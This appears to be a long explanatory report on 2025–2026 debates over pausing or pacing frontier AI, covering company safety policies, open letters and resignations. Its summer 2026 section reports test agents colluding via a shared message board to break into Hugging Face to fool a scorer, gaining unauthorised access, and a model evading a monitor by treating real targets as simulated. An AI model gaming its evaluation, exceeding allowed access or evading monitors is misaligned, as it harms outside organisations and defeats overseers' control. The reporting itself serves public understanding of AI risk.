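People could still change how fast AI arrives. One company stopping alone may make little difference, but an agreement among the few leading companies, or a law binding them all, could plausibly delay AI by several years. Grace thinks even a year or two could be very valuable. Researchers would have longer to work on safety, and governments that refuse to cooperate now might change their minds. Public opinion can also shift quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic.

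### Calls for a ban on superintelligence

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train modern AI without choosing or understanding the goals it ends up with. A superintelligence made this way, they say, would pursue its own goals, and people would die as a side effect. They want an international treaty to stop anyone from building one.

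If they are right about the danger, there is no reason to race, because the winner dies too. Few experts are that certain. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence whose author found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk of extinction or that it poses none. Soares does not want a permanent ban. He has written that a superintelligence with the right goals would be the best way to fill the universe with flourishing.

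That same month, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michael Trazzi outside Google DeepMind's in London. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop developing advanced AI. Trazzi asked DeepMind to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to stop too. In the game where a company gets only 2 points for racing alone, it loses nothing by making such a promise if the others refuse, and the promise could start an agreement if they accept. Neither company met the strikers' demands.

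On 22 October the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

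More than 1,000 experts and public figures signed at first, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon also signed, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The total later passed 50,000, including five Nobel laureates, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Their range makes it harder to dismiss the worry as belonging to one profession or party, but it is weak evidence about the technology because most of them had no special knowledge of it.

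Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but they did not sign this one. There was still worry inside the companies. Nine days earlier, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had published a speech on his fears about AI, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark (2025) wrote that something is happening inside these systems that people can neither fully explain nor predict, and called this "inherently very scary".

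A company could have supported the ban and kept training its next model, as long as it denied that the model would be a superintelligence. News reports of the statement described superintelligence differently, which shows how much room there was for such a denial. The Decoder described systems that outthink people at nearly every mental task, while Bloomberg described AI "vastly more capable than humans". A model might meet the first description years before the second. The conditions for lifting the ban were equally vague. The signatories did not say how large a majority of scientists would count as a consensus, how public support would be measured, or who would decide whether both conditions had been met.

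## Early 2026: a few companies set the pace

Limits on AI would be much easier to agree on and enforce if only a few companies had to obey them. In early 2026 a few companies built all the strongest models, but others were only months behind.

Building and running such models is expensive. In June Tom's Hardware reported that the four largest cloud companies were on course to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure during 2026. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times put the total planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025. In July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies in this group, so a few suppliers could in principle slow them down, though the suppliers make money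 by speeding them up.

The leading companies also reach many people. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, about a tenth of the world's population.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the top of the index since 2023. GPT-4 led for about a year, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. The count may overstate how often rivals overtook each other, because a company could end its own model's lead by releasing a better one.

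### Short leads leave less time for testing

Suppose a company has a model that would lead for seven weeks if released today. If the company spends four more weeks testing it and competitors keep to their schedules, its lead shrinks to three weeks. If every company tests for four weeks longer, the lead stays at seven weeks. Companies face the same choice as in the two-company game, and they face it every couple of months.

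Thorough testing takes up much of a seven-week lead. In its May 2025 safety policy, Anthropic aimed to complete a full assessment, and decide how to respond, within about a month of finding that a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. The company had earlier planned to do these assessments every three months, but extended the interval to six because its teams were testing often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Companies can do some of this work while a model is still in training, so a month of testing need not cause a month's delay.

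Some tests take much longer, such as watching people attempt laboratory work with and without a model to find out whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) supported a large trial of this kind, but found that stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Its models already passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone could not show that it was high.

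OpenAI's answer was to automate more of its testing. In April 2025 it described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with more frequent improvements to its models, alongside slower examinations by experts. Automated tests measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability, so they are most useful for deciding which models need a closer look. The Decoder noted reports at the time that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Better tools might explain part of that, but they would not speed up a laboratory trial.

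### How quickly others catch up

Epoch AI's figures also show how quickly the technology spreads. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the models. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

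The leaders therefore have only months before others offer something similar. If a leading company withheld a dangerous model, people could probably download one of comparable general ability within the year. It is less certain that the downloaded model would match the withheld one in any particular dangerous skill, because the index averages over many skills. A follower may match the leaders' overall score but still be worse at breaking into computers, for example.

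It's also unclear how fast the followers would move if the leaders stopped. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger models, a method called distillation. Followers that rely on distillation would slow down if the leaders stopped, while those with their own research and chips would carry on and eventually take the lead.

Customers influence the speed of deployment too. The accounting firm KPMG chose to make Anthropic's model Claude available to all of its more than 276,000 employees. On GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is written, programmers and their AI tools recorded about one billion changes in 2025. By mid-2026 they were recording 275 million a week. No frontier company can force customers to adopt AI, and a firm that doubts a model's safety can refuse to buy it. But customers can choose only among the models on sale, and they have no say over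 how companies use unreleased models for their own research. The claim that a few companies are in charge is strongest for this internal use, which is the kind of deployment that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

### LeCun's fear of central control

Yann LeCun also objects to a few companies having so much power, but he draws the opposite conclusion about limits. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a small number of companies in control of AI, an outcome he called a catastrophe. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, so whoever controls the assistants could influence what whole countries read and believe. He wants open models that many groups can adapt to their own languages and values.

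An obedient AI system would do just as much harm as a disobedient one if a company or government used it to control public opinion. LeCun's argument therefore holds even if he is wrong about how soon AI will match people.

The main reply is that open models create a different danger, because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards. Anthropic conceded in its 2025 policy that a model with published weights might be unable to pass the company's tests against misuse, because further training easily removes safeguards.

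As with regulatory capture, the effect depends largely on the rule. Licences that only a large firm could afford would do what LeCun fears, while a ceiling on the largest training runs would mostly restrain the richest companies. For now the four-month gap gives some protection against central control, but that protection would be much weaker if the leaders' own AI began doing most of their research and they pulled away from everyone else.

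### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that was about to build AGI. But in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that it may "adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Critics singled out this line, according to Fortune (2025).

The framework, OpenAI's main set of safety rules, has two danger levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. OpenAI allowed itself to lower these requirements only after rigorously confirming that a rival had acted without similar precautions. It would also have to:

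- judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- admit publicly that it was making the change;
- keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove it.

The last condition would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. If they rated 8 out of 10 and the rival's rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be the more careful of the two. The first condition would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

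The reasoning behind the clause fits misuse better than loss of control. A terrorist who can already get help from an unguarded model gains little from a second one, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less harm than before. But a rival's poorly controlled system doesn't make OpenAI's any safer. Suppose each such system has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Two of them would bring the risk to almost 10 per cent. If five companies each added one, reasoning that it would increase the risk only slightly, the total would be about 23 per cent.

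Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. By then, the company had learned how its own test agents behaved without enough containment. That November, OpenAI accepted in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its newer safety requirements slow its releases.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic said it would have to temporarily pause training stronger models if it could not yet follow the safety procedures they required. It hoped that wanting to resume training would motivate its staff to solve the safety problems, and that other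 companies would copy the policy.

The May 2025 version was more specific. If a model needed the third level of security and Anthropic could not yet provide it, the company would pause training any model at least as capable until it could. As a last resort, it would withdraw the model that lacked the security from customers or delete it. But a footnote contained an exception much like OpenAI's. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would add only a small risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

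In version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Whether it will delay now depends on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
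|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

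The table has no row for a careless competitor that is level with Anthropic or ahead of it. Anthropic made no commitment to delay in that situation, which is the one where people worry most about a race. The first row may rarely apply, because no model since GPT-4 has led for much longer than three months. "Highly capable" is also a demanding test. In version 3.0 it meant roughly that a model could produce two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

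Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had expected danger thresholds to be clear, so that crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence turned out to be ambiguous. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it expected to need were beyond any single company. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". And if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace, and those who had paused could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. In a shorter explanation reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

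The point about state hackers could support the opposite decision. Under the old policy, Anthropic should not train a model that nobody could protect. The point is a reason to continue only if someone else would build the model anyway, so the whole case depends on the argument about competitors. Anthropic also gave up the promise before learning the consequences of keeping it. It conceded that the situation it described, where one developer pauses and others race ahead with weak safeguards, had not yet arisen.

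Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some now considered every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. The footnote complicates the charge, because the earlier policy was never unconditional. But that policy allowed weaker safeguards only once a rival was passing a threshold without them, whereas version 3.0 removed the general pledge without waiting for that to happen. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), pointed out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. The company also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

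Anthropic later revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* twice. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the table does not cover, and described this as mostly a clarification. But in July it made the test for a "highly capable" model harder to meet, according to the policy's changelog. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while new ideas became twice as hard to find, Anthropic would not consider the test met, even though its research depended heavily on AI. The company reasoned that progress in such a case could be expected to continue without accelerating.

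### Two resignations in February 2026

In the same month, two researchers left leading companies and publicly explained why. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, posted his resignation letter on 9 February, about two weeks before version 3.0. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, including AI and biological weapons. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is for people, including those at Anthropic, to act on their values. But he described no dangerous model or incident, and did not ask the company to slow down. His letter shows that someone close to the safety work was deeply uneasy, but it is little evidence of how likely people are to lose control of AI.

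Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, explained in the New York Times on 11 February why she had left. OpenAI had just started testing advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on these conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, but she suggested independent oversight of how companies use the conversations and other ways to pay for free access.

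Hitzig objected to a business practice, so her resignation should not count as a warning about loss of control. But it is relevant to whether commercial pressure changes what the companies are willing to do. She thought it would, and Anthropic named competition as a reason when it changed its policy later that month.

### "When AI builds itself"

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about how much of the company's work AI was now doing. They reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code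 without accounting for quality.

Research had changed as well. In one experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is a safety problem. The researchers measured the gap in results between training with weak supervision and training on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of this gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

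Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments where a researcher had gone off course and asked models to suggest a better step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. In April it preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time, which suggests that people's judgement was still very valuable. Anthropic produced these figures itself, partly using its own model as the judge.

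Favaro and Clark thought full recursive self-improvement was possible but not inevitable. They feared that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could multiply as models built their successors, until people lost control of them. They also wrote that faster coding might speed up the whole process less than expected. If coding took half of all development time and became eight times as fast, the total time would fall only to about 56 per cent of what it was, because the other half would take as long as before. At Anthropic, human code review had already become a bottleneck. A shortage of computing power could become another. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks it might not slow self-improvement until a late stage. Epoch AI answers that progress would stall much sooner if AI researchers need more chips for experiments to make use of more ideas.

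Favaro and Clark wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause", so that society and alignment research could keep up. They promised that Anthropic would help develop ways for companies to check on one another. If such checks existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) overstated this request, reporting that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion.

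Anthropic's offer stated an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, and the checks did not yet exist, so the company could make it without slowing anything in June. The offer might still help to start an agreement, like the promise that the hunger striker Michael Trazzi had wanted from Google DeepMind.

Favaro and Clark argued that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would achieve much less because it would mainly change who was in front. They were probably right that Anthropic would lose its place if it paused for a few months, since leads were about seven weeks. But the next company would then be under somewhat less pressure, because it would have one fewer competitor close behind it.

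Favaro and Clark thought a meaningful joint pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to verify that the others had stopped, although training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Nuclear treaties had solved similar problems, but the inspection systems and trust took decades to build, and they did not think the world had that long. Someone would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes, questions they left open.

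## Summer 2026: test agents break out and staff call for a way to slow down

Until July 2026, warnings about losing control of AI were mostly forecasts. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. More than a thousand staff at frontier AI companies also asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

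On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave each other messages in a shared system.

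OpenAI let three outside researchers from the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research work at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. At the height of the attack, over 90 per cent of the agents using the message board quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that this was unethical and outside their task.

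OpenAI (2026) first reported that the models had gone to extreme lengths to find the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents had already got a correct answer by cheating, and they reasoned that the scorer would reject it because they had cheated. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got their answers, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Greenblatt (2026) added in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. These conclusions rest largely on the agents' written reasoning, which can leave things out.

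Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise the message board existed. They fixed the faults they knew about and let the tests resume. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events a day later.

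### Anthropic finds its own cases

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left them connected to it. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

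At first Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of an exercise. It withdrew much of that judgment in a later assessment, which also added a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic now thought that Mythos 5 had explained away considerable evidence that its targets were real. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

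In July Anthropic had also found it reassuring that an internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real, but in most of the reruns the model kept attacking. Companies write their first accounts of such incidents quickly and about their own products, so those accounts are likely to be revised.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had connected the model to the internet deliberately, so not every case resulted from a connection left open by mistake.

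### How much control people lost

People regained control in each of these cases. OpenAI ended its test runs, then deactivated and encrypted the internal model that had driven most of the attack. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of Claude working on its assigned task, with no sign of other goals. None of these cases was close to the permanent loss of control that the strictest definitions require.

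The conditions were also unusual, because both companies had told the models to break into something and had switched off safeguards that protect the public, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic believes the same about its three main incidents. But one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

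These points are more reassuring about products on sale than about work inside the companies. Developers have to test each new model without its safeguards to find out what it can do, so the same conditions will arise again with stronger models.

The incidents also weaken one reason for thinking loss of control was still far off. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found that agents lost track of long tasks. OpenAI's agents partly got around this by dividing up the work and leaving notes for each other. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved the same results, so tests on one agent at a time may underestimate what many can do together.

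OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but its alarm only went off nine days after the agents found working Hugging Face logins on 10 July. Norbert Wiener had worried about this kind of delay in 1960.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one people get. The investigation supports her account of what the agents did much better than it supports this forecast. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that two disclosures in nine days mean the risk is no longer hypothetical, though they do not establish a pattern across the industry.

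### What the employees asked for

Employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. They asked only for the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Unlike the 2023 pause letter, *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask anyone to stop training models.

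The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research, and that there is a "real risk" that AI capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They said society "may need the option to buy time". They did not mention Hugging Face or human extinction, and they did not say when anyone should use the tools or who would decide.

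This let people who disagreed about slowing down sign the same text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed but did not want to stop AI development.

Some headlines missed the difference between asking for a slowdown and asking for the option to slow down later. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, began by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development, and the newsletter The AI Daily Brief used a similar title, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, explained that staff had asked for the option. Some signatories did want a slowdown, however. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that "to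 survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

### Who signed, and why

The statement launched with 1,134 signatures. A day later, Mowshowitz (thezvi) gave a total of 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August, and the total later reached 1,386. Signatories included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to run the company Safe Superintelligence, also signed.

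Mowshowitz also reproduced an early count by company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories on 28 July | Estimated staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Mowshowitz noticed that hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI seemed to have signed. Across the three companies in the table, about 4 per cent of staff signed. The other 96 per cent may have disagreed, not heard of the statement in time or preferred not to sign anything. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

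Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so it was not a revolt against management, which the 2024 Right to Warn letter partly was. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped word it, according to notes reproduced in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. The companies' support made it safer for employees to sign, but it also makes their signatures weaker evidence that they are willing to defy their employers.

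OpenAI's endorsement was cautious. The company said AI progress might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would have to pace it. Altman sounded more urgent in a podcast released the same day, saying society might need time to prepare for the new capabilities. Anthropic linked its support to its June research on AI building AI. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately respond.

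John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge". Researchers at rival companies may each be willing to slow down without knowing that the others are, and they can all find out at once from a public list of names. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

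Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed as Xerxes argued that people can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Anthropic's experience supports this, since its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5.

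### What the tools would have to do

The signatories did not describe the tools they wanted, but pacing automated AI research would require measuring it, checking what companies are doing, and holding companies and countries to an agreement.

It is hard to measure how much a model speeds up research because its test scores don't show this directly. Suppose governments agreed that AI may at most double the speed of a company's research. If the company now makes 30 units of progress a year and would make 10 without AI, its research is three times as fast, which breaks the limit. But nobody can observe the progress it would have made without AI. If the company estimates 15 units instead of 10, its research appears to be only twice as fast, which is within the limit.

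Inspectors would also need to know what a company uses its chips for. The same data centre can serve customers, train a new model or run thousands of research agents, and its electricity use alone would not show which. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted his own company to start by being more open about its training, internal deployment and pace of progress.

Robert O'Callahan, another signatory, argued in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that checking on China might be easier than people expect, because the leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights and outsiders would notice if they stopped. But outsiders can't use published weights to check on models a company keeps to itself. Amodei had warned the day before the statement that the most dangerous models might be trained in secret.

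In the United States, rival companies that agree to slow their products could be breaking competition law. Penington raised this problem, and a month later Anthropic said any mechanism for pacing should be "lawful". Congress could fix this by passing an exemption or setting the limits itself. American law cannot bind China, so an international agreement would need consequences for cheating that outweigh the gains.

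### Too timid or self-serving

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the signatories had played down the danger. He approved of their warning that capability might outrun control, but objected to the mild opening line that a better future is "not guaranteed". He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that people would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about its chance of collapsing. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would restrain a superintelligence that could improve itself.

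Mowshowitz agreed with some of this, but thought a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. The statement's early backing supports his view, though nobody tested a blunter version. The drawback of the milder wording is that a reader can't tell how much danger any particular signatory had in mind.

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky mocked the signatories for asking the government to stop work they were doing themselves. This is unfair to most of them, because an engineer who stops work will not stop the company. The criticism is stronger when applied to chief executives and chief scientists. According to *The AI Daily Brief*, people of that standing could have proposed a date, some draft criteria or a coalition of companies.

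The technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer was outraged that two leading companies wanted global limits on the whole sector, which he thought would leave China free to continue. O'Callahan replied that he knew some of the signatories and believed they were sincere. Sincere signatories could still support a rule that happens to help their employers, but the statement contained no rule, so it is too early to tell who would benefit from one.

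Christian Catalini, an economist, asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The statement asks for an international effort because a slowdown by one country might fail, so his objection applies more to a country acting alone than to the statement's proposal. Persuading China would still be hard. The day before the statement, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism", according to *The AI Daily Brief*. O'Callahan conceded that an agreement would be very difficult but thought China had as much interest in controlling AI as anyone else.

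*The AI Daily Brief* also doubted that the US government was fit to manage this, and warned that the government would not give back the power it gained. The signatories did not address this real drawback of their request. But companies can't make a treaty with China themselves.

Four days before the statement, Nvidia got OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft to back a letter in favour of open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI therefore supported both open weights and the ability to slow frontier development. The two positions are compatible as long as open models remain less capable than the leading models.

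### The companies halt some of their own work

Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some training and testing without waiting for anyone to build the tools. OpenAI did so because of the Hugging Face incident and because its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its safety framework, as it announced on 7 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such abilities.

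| Company | What it stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted, with some smaller experiments still on hold on 1 September |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests | From 23 July, with internal tests stopped only briefly | Internal and outside tests had resumed by 31 August |
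| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August |

Neither company announced a halt to pretraining. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had paused "training of unreleased models", but Anthropic said it had paused only the riskier of the simulated environments where a model practises tasks.

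The companies used the time to isolate their test systems better and to watch their models more closely. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring needs about a fifth as much computing power as running the models it watches. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

Before restarting its largest run, OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company also tested Astra on tasks modelled on the Hugging Face incident. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra can often recognise a test, so its restraint may not carry over fully to real situations.

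The pauses lasted only weeks, and each company decided for itself when its precautions were good enough. Outsiders had no way to check what had stopped. The two companies paused at about the same time, though they had no agreement to do so, so neither gave the other as much of a lead as it would have by stopping alone.

On 31 August Anthropic said that a single company can decide to put safety before speed, but that pacing the whole field requires companies and governments to coordinate. It wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. This went further than the July statement, which asked only for the tools to be developed. In September Amodei published his first essay on how such pacing might work. The same month, OpenAI halted training again after another of its agents got around its restrictions.

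## September and October 2026: company heads call for a slower pace

On 8 September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed. President Trump did not, and at the end of the month he and six companies signed an accord on safety checks that contained no limit on speed.

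### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He denied that this was marketing, and said senior people express more fear in private than to journalists. The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026).

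Coxon expected that AI systems could soon hack anything, transform a field overnight and acquire real power and resources. Yeniçağ's Turkish report *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* quotes his thread at length. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not taken the danger to heart. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understand it well but go on building such systems because they believe nobody else will act responsibly and so they have to get there first. Coxon called this an arrogant gamble that a private company should not start.

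He had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on his interview with the Wall Street Journal, says he found the company's safety efforts sincere. But he concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. He thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

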